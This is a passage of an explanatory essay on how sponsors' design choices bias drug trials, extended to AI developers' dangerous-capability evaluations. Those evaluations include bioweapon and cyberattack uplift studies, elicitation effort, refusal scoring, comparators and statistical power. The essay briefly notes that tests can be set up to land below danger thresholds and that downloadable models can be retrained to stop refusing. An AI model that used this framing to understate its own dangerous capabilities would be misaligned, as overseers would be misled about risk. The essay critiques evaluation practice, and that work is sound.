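Design and selective publication can also work together. Suppose a company runs four trials with different entry rules and publishes only the one in which its drug did best. If the drug did best because of that trial's entry rules, both design and selective publication contributed to the published result. Adding the other three trials would reduce the sponsor's measured advantage, and Oostrom's method would attribute the whole reduction to publication.

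Design may also matter more for harms than for benefits, as the studies of inhaled steroids suggest.

### Do companies win because they drop weak drugs early?

A high success rate in phase 3 can simply mean that phase 2 trials screened out most of the drugs that don't work. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate drugs work, and phase 2 trials succeed for 80 percent of those and 2.5 percent of the rest. About 34 drugs then go on to phase 3, and 32 of them work. If the phase 3 trials have 90 percent power, about 86 percent will succeed, even though every trial was fair and the company published them all.

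Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, looked for p-hacking in results from the US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below 0.05. If it were common, many p-values would fall just below 0.05. They found no such cluster overall, but in phase 3 trials by small companies, the number of results jumped at the cut-off.

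Significant results were also more common in phase 3 than in phase 2. Adda and colleagues linked the trials across phases and found that good early results made a company more likely to continue. This selective continuation explained almost all of the excess for large companies, but only part of it for small ones. Small companies may therefore be withholding some results or adjusting some analyses, perhaps because a single failure can threaten the business.

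This is good evidence that large companies' success in phase 3 owes a lot to sound earlier research, but weaker evidence that their designs are neutral. If a company uses a placebo and a convenient surrogate endpoint in both phases, its drug will benefit in both, and comparing the phases won't reveal the advantage. The registry is also incomplete. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 reporting law complied with it, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone.

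Oostrom also found that companies tend to test the more effective drugs. Before adjusting for which drug was tested, the sponsored groups' advantage was 0.38, about twice the advantage for the same drug. Part of that difference arises only because placebos always count as unsponsored. Better drugs can't explain the same-drug advantage, because it compares each drug with itself.

### Should reviewers mark a trial down for its funding?

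The disagreement about causes affects whether people who review medical evidence should treat funding as a source of bias. In 2013, reviewers using Cochrane's standard checklist judged six sources of bias in each trial, and funding wasn't one of them. Lisa Bero, senior author of the Cochrane review on sponsorship, argued that it should be. She thought the evidence showed a bias related to funding that the existing items didn't capture, and that reviewers shouldn't have to identify and measure every mechanism before taking it into account.

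Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that experienced professionals usually run industry trials according to detailed procedures. He saw little evidence that their methods were flawed more often than those of other trials, or that fraud was more common. He thought the main problems were unreported trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of comparator.

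According to Sterne, reviewers can address these problems better when they combine trials. When a company hides its failed trials, the published ones may still be accurate. The error arises only when a reviewer averages them and treats the result as complete. Sterne wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely, search especially hard for missing results when a company supplied most of the evidence, and question the company's comparators. He also recommended network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons to rank all the available treatments.

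Sterne's position fits Oostrom's results better, since unpublished trials seem to explain much of the sponsorship effect. A funding item would also do little to separate good trials from bad ones in cardiovascular medicine, where companies fund most trials. But Bero's point still matters when reviewers don't know which trials are missing. They can't correct for those trials, but they can use the funder's identity to judge where missing trials are more likely.

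Nejstgaard and colleagues' results suggest that the funder's role in a trial may be more informative than the funder's identity. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, recommends that trial reports state the funder's exact role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This information helps readers judge the comparator, the entry criteria and the risk of selective reporting.

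### Do doctors already discount sponsored trials?

Trials designed to favour the sponsor's drug would do less harm if doctors took the funding source into account. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether they do in 2012 by giving 269 American internists summaries of invented trials, which varied in rigour (low, medium or high) and stated funder (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or none). Darrow (2012), in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, reports that the doctors recognised the differences in rigour but were less willing to believe and act on a company-funded trial, even when it was large and well designed.

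Two features of the experiment may have increased the discount. The summaries of company-funded trials also disclosed the lead author's financial tie to the company, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

Studies that hid their purpose found that readers discounted industry-funded research little or not at all. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 real abstracts with the drugs' names removed. Naming the company that paid changed the doctors' confidence by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale (−0.6 to 1.0). Disclosing the authors' financial ties as well lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure, which could be due to chance. However,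 the study was designed to detect only large differences.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found much the same among 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read about an invented antipsychotic. Those who saw a funding disclosure rated the trial's credibility at 4.6 out of 10, and the others at 4.8. Yet when asked directly whether a drug company can influence study results, the psychiatrists rated their agreement at 8 out of 10 on average. Doctors evidently know about the problem but don't reliably apply that knowledge when they read an abstract.

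The discount they found worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that some discount may be rational, because readers can't see withheld data or unpublished trials. It is hard to know how large the discount should be. A doctor who discounts every sponsored trial equally will be too harsh on a comparison with the best rival at full dose, and probably too lenient on a comparison with a weak rival.

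Oostrom estimates that if regulators and doctors make no allowance for sponsorship, removing its effect on trial results would lower the approval rate for the drugs in the sample from 77 to 70 percent and reduce prescriptions by 8 to 18 percent. Both estimates assume that better trial results cause the approvals and prescriptions that follow them.

### An experiment that would isolate design

None of these studies changed who designed a trial while keeping everything else the same, but an experiment could. For each of several dozen pairs of approved drugs, the maker of one drug and a team with no financial stake would each write a protocol, with the same budget. The organisers would choose one of the two protocols at random, hire the same contractor to run it either way, and publish every result. A consistent difference in results between the companies' protocols and the independent ones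 would then have to come from design.

The organisers would need two versions of the experiment. In the first, they would fix the comparator and endpoint and measure how much the remaining choices changed the drug's apparent benefit. In the second, the designers could choose the comparator and endpoint too. The effects would then not be directly comparable, but the organisers could ask experts who didn't know who had designed each trial whether its result supported using the drug.

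The first version alone would require many patients. Suppose about half of all patients respond to treatment, and the company's protocols add 5 percentage points to its drug's lead. A 90 percent chance of detecting this effect would require about 8,400 patients under each type of protocol, or 84 trials of 200 patients in total. The number would be even higher if the effect of design varied from drug to drug.

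Researchers could learn something at lower cost by repeating a sponsored trial with one suspect design feature changed, as Heres and colleagues suggested for the antipsychotics. They could also collect the full protocols of every registered trial of the same pair of drugs, published or not, and record the dose limits, run-in periods and previous treatments missing from Oostrom's data. Companies and independent researchers would still have chosen their own trials, but the range from −38 to 45 percent might narrow enough to be useful.

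## What changes when someone without a stake designs the trial?

Nobody has randomly assigned trials to company and independent designers, but governments have sometimes paid for comparisons that companies avoided. The best-known examples are three US trials of drugs already on sale. In each, an older or cheaper drug did about as well as most of its expensive rivals.

### ALLHAT

By the early 1990s, doctors could treat high blood pressure with diuretics, which are cheap tablets that make the kidneys pass more salt and water, or with several newer, more expensive kinds of drug. The newer drugs had won approval because they lowered blood pressure. Diuretics did too, and long trials had shown that they prevented strokes. Even so, diuretic use had declined during the 1980s and early 1990s, according to NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)*.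 A company selling one of the newer drugs had little reason to compare it with a diuretic, because if the two worked equally well, doctors could choose the cheaper one.

The NHLBI, the heart institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began that comparison, a trial called ALLHAT, in 1994. It enrolled 42,418 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease, according to *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality*. Participants took either the diuretic chlorthalidone or one of three newer drugs: amlodipine, lisinopril or doxazosin. The trial cost $102 million over eight years (*A quasi-experimental test of an intervention*), or about $2,400 per patient. Drug companies supplied tablets and Pfizer contributed some money, but the institute designed the comparison.

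The investigators stopped the doxazosin part in 2000 because patients on doxazosin had developed heart failure at about twice the rate of those on chlorthalidone. Doxazosin lowers blood pressure and slightly improves cholesterol, so a trial that relied on those surrogates would have missed the heart failure. The other 33,357 patients were followed for about five years on average. The table shows the estimated share of patients who had each event within six years.

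| Event | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary disease (primary endpoint) | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

A designer with nothing to sell can still disadvantage one of the drugs, and this trial wasn't entirely fair to lisinopril. Doctors usually add a diuretic when lisinopril isn't enough, but doing so here would have blurred the comparison with chlorthalidone. NEJM Clinician notes that the extra drugs on offer were atenolol, reserpine and clonidine, and that atenolol adds little to lisinopril. Patients on lisinopril ended up with systolic pressure about 2 points higher than those on chlorthalidone, which may explain some of the extra strokes.

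ALLHAT soon changed the guidelines but had less effect on prescriptions. The national guideline of 2003 recommended diuretics as the first choice for most patients. Studies then found a 5–10% increase in patients starting treatment with diuretics, according to *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*. *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* calls the uptake "insubstantial". One likely reason is that nobody makes much money promoting a cheap generic.

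Experience in Canada suggests that somebody has to take the evidence to doctors. *First-Line First?* tracked prescriptions for older people in British Columbia before ALLHAT reported. The share who started treatment on a diuretic rose in late 1995 and 1996, when a university group mailed two letters about diuretics to every prescribing doctor in the province. It then stayed at about 30 percent, although evidence for them kept accumulating.

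### CATIE

Drug companies' trials had suggested that the newer antipsychotics were easier to tolerate than haloperidol and might work better, though some of these trials used excessive doses of haloperidol. When trials compared the newer drugs with each other, the results usually favored the sponsor's drug.

In 2001 the US National Institute of Mental Health began CATIE, a trial that assigned 1,493 people with chronic schizophrenia to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, an older drug that causes fewer movement problems than haloperidol. The primary endpoint was the time until a patient stopped the assigned drug for any reason. Within 18 months, 64 percent of the patients assigned olanzapine had stopped taking it, compared with 74 percent for risperidone, 75 percent for perphenazine, 79 percent for ziprasidone and 82 percent for quetiapine. Perphenazine did not differ significantly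 from any of the newer drugs on this endpoint. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but it also caused the most weight gain.

Critics objected that patients could take up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, above the label's maximum of 20 mg, while risperidone was capped at 6 mg, within its usual range. Although the trial was publicly funded, the companies had influenced these limits by advising on the doses of their own drugs. Some patients were also randomly assigned to the drug they were already taking, and more had entered the trial on olanzapine than on any other drug, which probably improved olanzapine's results.

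The dropouts are harder to interpret. Stopping a drug matters to patients and doctors, so it is a reasonable endpoint, but it counts a patient who stops because he still hears voices the same as one who stops because he has gained too much weight. About three-quarters of patients were off their first drug by the end, so the trial also provides little evidence about how the drugs compare after 18 months of continuous use. People who already had tardive dyskinesia, a lasting movement disorder, could not receive perphenazine, so CATIE can't show that it is as safe for them as the newer drugs.

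American doctors did not return to perphenazine in large numbers, but the trial made it much harder to argue that the newer drugs were better as a group.

### CATT

Genentech sold both drugs in the third comparison. Its eye drug ranibizumab (Lucentis) treats wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels destroy central vision. In one of the company's trials, patients on ranibizumab gained about 7 letters on an eye chart after a year, while those given sham injections lost about 10. Doctors had also begun treating the disease with small injections of bevacizumab (Avastin), a Genentech cancer drug that blocks the same protein. A dose of ranibizumab cost about $2,000 and a dose of bevacizumab about $50, so Genentech stood to lose revenue if a trial showed that the two worked equally well.

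The National Eye Institute, also part of the NIH, paid for the comparison, a trial called CATT. It enrolled 1,208 patients starting in 2008 and set a noninferiority margin of 5 letters. After a year of monthly injections, patients gained 8.0 letters on bevacizumab and 8.5 on ranibizumab, and the confidence interval for the difference was well within the margin.

At those prices, a patient having monthly injections would save $23,400 a year by using bevacizumab. If a trial cost $35 million, Oostrom's average for late-stage trials, the savings from about 1,500 patients in one year would cover it. Many American eye doctors were already using bevacizumab, so CATT mostly gave them and their patients better support for a choice they had made on limited evidence.

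CATT did not settle whether bevacizumab is as safe as ranibizumab. In the first year, 24 percent of patients on bevacizumab had a serious medical problem outside the eye, compared with 19 percent on ranibizumab. The difference may have been due to chance, since most of the excess was in conditions not previously linked to drugs of this type, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in strokes or deaths.

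### Who pays for trials like these?

A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to pay the Italian Medicines Agency 5 percent of what they spend on promotion to doctors, excluding salaries. Half the money goes to independent research and half to drugs for rare and life-threatening diseases. The agency funded ShortHER, a trial that tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab could replace the usual year, a question with no commercial appeal for the company selling it. Among 1,254 women, the hazard ratio for recurrence, a new cancer or death with the short course was 1.13, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.42. The upper end of that interval exceeded the limit of 1.29, so the trial failed to show noninferiority. But the short course caused only about a third as many heart problems, which might matter more to a woman with a weak heart and a low risk of recurrence.

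The United States has a similar funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in 2010 to compare existing treatments. Its money comes from the Treasury and from a small yearly fee that health plans pay for each person they cover. PCORI funded ADAPTABLE, which compared 81 mg and 325 mg of aspirin a day in 15,076 people with heart disease. The two doses gave almost the same results, but about 42 percent of those assigned the higher dose switched to the lower one, which could have made a real difference hard to detect.

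These budgets are small next to industry's. The members of PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, report spending around $100 billion a year on research and development. PCORI awards several hundred million dollars a year, and Italy's research fund has had tens of millions of euros at most, about enough for one pivotal trial. The NIH has almost $50 billion, but spends much of it on laboratory research.

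Public trials also tend to come late, because someone must first notice that the companies have left a question open. ALLHAT's results came out eight years after the trial began. By then, doctors were prescribing losartan and similar drugs, which had reached the market too late to be included. CATIE's investigators had to add ziprasidone partway through. The FDA approved a third drug for the same eye disease in the year CATT's results came out. Running public trials before approval would avoid this problem, but the government would then pay to test many drugs that fail.

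### What Operation TrialBlazer changes

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of trial reforms intended mainly to stop early trials moving to China and Australia. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its application to begin human testing. Ethics review and contracts can then take up to another 13 months. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the announcement is mostly proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots, with little binding law.

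Under the FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a pilot for first-in-human trials, "qualified research institutions" would help companies develop and review their protocols and the supporting laboratory and manufacturing data. These institutions could be university hospitals, regulatory advisers or contract research organisations, the firms that companies already hire to run trials. The FDA would see the institutions' recommendations and review each part of the application as it was finished.

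The company still owns the application and can reject the advice, and only the FDA can decide whether the trial may start. After the pilot, the FDA expects companies to pay the institutions directly and will not help set the fees. In its notice, the agency asks how an institution can review a protocol objectively while working as the company's partner.

The FDA opened applications for the pilot on September 15, according to its announcement of the final design (FDA, 2026). An institution can apply together with a company, and the agency aims to choose the participants by December 18 (Nguyen, *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*). A company can therefore apply with an adviser it already knows. In November the acting commissioner reported significant interest (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*), but the pilot has no results yet.

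Supporters think early expert advice will prevent mistakes that delay trials. USC Schaeffer Center's *Comments on Expedited Investigational New Drug Program* (2026) calls the pilot "a valuable step", and ACRO (2026), the trade group for contract research organisations, supports the aim but wanted a workshop before the launch. MRCT Center (2026), a clinical trials policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, also thinks the idea is worth testing. It wants the staff who assess a company's application to be separate from those who advise the company, and a ban on fees that depend on a favourable outcome. It also wants disagreements between the company, the institution and the FDA to stay visible in the record.

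In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that analyses medical products, opposes the plan as proposed. It argues that an institution hoping for repeat business may play down warning signs from animal studies or endorse a riskier dose. It wants the FDA to receive the institution's unedited assessment and the public to learn of any changes the company makes to it. The centre also doubts that FDA review causes much delay, since the agency put only 125 of 1,410 new applications (8.9 percent) on hold in 2013. That figure is old, and HHS places most of the delay before and after the FDA's 30-day review, though if HHS is right, fewer holds won't save much time either.

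Disclosing the fees would help only under some conditions. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, told the workshop described by the National Academies that disclosure can improve advice where the professional norm is to put the patient or client first. For an institution in the pilot, the client is the company, whose interests may differ from the volunteers'.

*Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that BIO, the biotechnology trade group, fears instead an extra layer of review if the FDA has to check both the institution's work and the original data. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, asked what the institutions would add when the FDA had already given enough advice. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that a pilot with free advice reveals little about what will happen when companies pay market rates.

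Even if the pilot works well, it will mostly affect starting doses, dose increases and safety checks in the first volunteers. It doesn't change the comparator or endpoint of a phase 3 trial. TrialBlazer includes two other relevant proposals. The draft guidance on relying on one pivotal trial makes the design of that trial more important. The NIH also plans to support fewer underpowered studies, but this applies only to trials it funds.

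### Which choices have left the sponsor's hands?

Regulators have taken the most control over the size of safety trials, but only for particular drugs, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020. The FDA also strongly influences the choice of endpoints, though mainly by accepting or rejecting what a company proposes.

Companies have given up less control over the comparator, because German and European officials usually name their preferred comparator too late to change the main trial. The FDA can put a cancer drug trial on hold if the company hasn't justified its doses, but no regulator routinely sets the dose of the rival drug.

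Companies have kept the most control over which patients enter their trials, and the FDA mainly offers advice on that choice. Registration lets outsiders see some of a company's design choices, but the company still makes them. A public funder can make all the design choices itself, as the NIH did in ALLHAT, but usually only after the drug has been on sale for years.

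## Do the same choices arise when AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities?

Companies that build AI models also design most of the dangerous capability assessments for them, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer usually runs several of these tests before releasing a model and publishes the results in a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. The developer makes much the same design choices as a drug company, and those choices can bias the results in much the same ways.

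### Why a safety trial is the closest parallel

A drug company needs a good trial result before it can sell a new drug. An AI developer can normally release a model without a regulator's approval, so it is more like a company testing the safety of a drug already on sale. The developer usually gains most from finding no danger, because an alarming result can delay the release, limit who may use the model, or require safeguards that inconvenience customers. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its filters will continue to block some harmless requests. Economic theory predicts that a company in this position will prefer a test too weak to change anyone's mind.

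The developer also decides what counts as a dangerous result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a drug company can't revise the limit the FDA applies to its trial.

### Uplift studies with very different answers

Much of the best evidence on whether AI models could help people develop biological weapons comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In January 2024, OpenAI published an early one with 50 biology experts and 50 students. It found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

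The largest laboratory study comes from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Together these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

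Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. There were some signs that AI helped, as 69 percent of the AI group grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

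The result surprised most forecasters. On average, they had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. After they learned the result and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak.

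*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect. Researchers at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, led the study. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had taken four of the eight tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

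The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large effect. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but it was a pilot with too few people to produce a significant result.

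Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known study by a developer of its own model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also describes a much larger trial, in which 527 teams worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Uplift was below the danger threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological tasks. The biological tasks caused the least concern.

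| Who designed the study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novices | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score without AI |
| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | 153 novices | Complete three laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent succeeded, against 6.6 percent without AI |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
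| UK AISI (Transformer) | Non-experts | Write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus | Almost 5 times as likely to succeed |

The type of task explains these results better than the designer's interests do. People gained a lot from AI when they had to write or calculate something, but little when they had to work with their hands. The results don't obviously follow those interests, since the developer's own study falls in the middle and outsiders found both the largest and the smallest effects.

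### Endpoint: answering questions or doing the work

A virology exam takes a developer only an afternoon to give to a model, but it is a surrogate endpoint for whether someone could use the model to make a virus. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had o3 and several newer models, but still seldom finished the work. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

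In drug trials, surrogate endpoints usually make the product look better than it is. In AI testing, their effect has changed over time. METR points out that companies could once use biology exams to help rule out danger, because their models did worse than experts. Now that models beat the experts, the exam results suggest danger, and laboratory trials and expert judgement are more likely to give reassuring results. A developer looking for reassurance would therefore have chosen an exam in 2023 and a laboratory trial in 2026. But the laboratory trial is also the more realistic test, so choosing it would not prove anything about the developer's motives.

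Tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrate the gap between a model's exam scores and what people can do with its help. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports a score of 0.574 on a virology exam, compared with 0.221 for experts. The model also passed the 0.80 mark on two long virology problems. But none of the people who used it to write protocols produced a complete one.

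The developer can also choose how much counts as success. Hong and colleagues required all three tasks, which suits the question of whether a novice could make a virus, but few people in either group completed them all. If they had made growing cells the primary endpoint and counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions, they would have found a statistically significant difference, 80 percent against 63 percent. They registered the stricter endpoint before the trial began, so readers know they didn't choose it after seeing the results.

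### Comparator: the internet or an earlier model

Most uplift studies compare people using AI with people using only the internet. This measures how much AI adds as a whole. A developer can instead compare its new model with an older one, which measures how much danger the new release adds.

Both questions are reasonable, but the second can hide a gradual increase. If each new model makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the fifth makes them 3.7 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. The same problem occurs in noninferiority trials, where it is called biocreep.

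The choice of earlier model also affects how large an improvement appears. In Anthropic's virology trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for people using its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement looks larger when the comparator is Opus 4.6 (2.3 fewer errors) than when it is Opus 4.5 (1.3 fewer). Anthropic reported the results for both earlier models.

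A developer could also use a competitor's model as the comparator. If anyone can already use that model, the comparison is a fair measure of the danger the new model adds, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses Mythos 5.1 as the comparator. The company found only modest differences between the two and gave the new model the same biological safeguards as the public versions of its predecessors. The comparison with an earlier model didn't weaken the precautions, because Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5.1 to be dangerous in some ways.

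An internet-only group is also getting harder to arrange. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and Active Site had to block those answers on the computers and the network. Four of the 76 people in its internet group admitted they had still used AI occasionally, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

### Dose: how hard the testers push the model

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent with the standard set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported both figures, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure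 danger, but if a danger test had a threshold of 80 percent and responded to the set-up in the same way, the developer could choose a set-up that put the model above or below the threshold.

Developers have a clear reason to try hard for a high score on tests they will use in advertising, and less reason to try hard on tests for dangerous capabilities, where they usually want a low score. Outsiders could check whether this affects testing by comparing how many attempts, tools and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) a developer allows the same model in each kind of test. This would resemble comparing risperidone doses in trials funded by its maker with those in trials funded by its rivals.

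*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that require software skills, ran each model at the maximum reasoning effort or token allowance that its developer supported. Other tests set tighter limits. In an RNA design test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens and two hours of tool use. That limit could be generous or far too low, depending on whether the score was still rising when the model reached it. A developer can show which is true by publishing scores at several allowances.

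When people use the model in a test, their skill is part of the dose, because it affects how much help they get. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so more use might not have helped.

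### Population: who uses the model, and with which safeguards

Novices and experts can gain different amounts from the same model. UK AISI commissioned a trial to test this at the research institute RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 157 people to attempt simulated cyberattacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

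A trial in novices therefore can't show that a model is safe in the hands of experts. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and its separate CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

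The developer must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that block such requests. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants who had AI encountered refusals. Hong and colleagues used models with the classifiers switched off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models had safeguards in place, but about 90 percent of the novices reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

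How testers score refusals can also change the result. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 49 of the other 70 correctly. If the testers leave out the refusals, as ABC-Bench does, the score is 70 percent. If they count each refusal as a failure, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested models alone on long virology problems, the score is 49 percent. The higher figure better indicates what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while the lower figure better indicates what an ordinary user would get. A developer that reported only the lower figure would be relying on safeguards that the testers had not tried to break.

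For this reason, developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse. Anthropic used one to measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. Such testing matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

### Power: how many people and how many attempts

Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone and 20 percent can with a model's help. A study with 50 people in each group would have about a 29 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance. If the smaller study found no significant difference, someone who had thought such a doubling 10 percent likely should still think it about 8 percent likely.

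Active Site planned its trial properly, but the trial had too little statistical power. Its researchers expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the three tasks. The tasks were harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues reported the problem, and nobody involved seems to have wanted a weak trial.

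Developers' trials are often far smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. With ten people in each group, a difference in the number of successes has to be very large to be statistically significant. If one person in the comparison group succeeded, at least seven in the other group would have to. Anthropic's 2025 trial shows that a small study can still give cause for concern if the effect is large enough.

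When a model works alone, the sample size is the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran each of four models ten times on their long virology problems. Ten attempts are enough for a rough average, but a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all ten about 60 percent of the time. A criminal can keep trying, so a low success rate may still be dangerous. With a hundred attempts, such a model would succeed at least once more than 99 percent of the time, and the extra attempts cost far less than recruiting more people.

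### What the newest system cards disclose

Developers publish a lot about their tests, including some unfavorable results. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had called the same decision for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

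These judgements depend heavily on a few people's opinions. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below the CB-2 threshold partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Only three experts assessed how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons. Expert judgement may be the best method available for a question this broad, but another three experts could easily have reached a different conclusion.

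OpenAI publishes a log of changes to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The log shows that after the model's release, the company revised some of its alignment tests, which examine how the model behaves rather than what it can do, and added the new results to the card in September (OpenAI, 2026).

Drug companies must describe their trials in a public registry before they run them, but AI developers don't have to do the same for their danger tests. An outsider can't tell whether the set-up in a system card was the only one the developer tried, or whether the developer chose the threshold before seeing the score. Active Site has shown that advance registration is possible. It registered its trial before the participants began, and its analysis plan before anyone on the research team knew who was in which group.

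### Where the parallel with drugs breaks down

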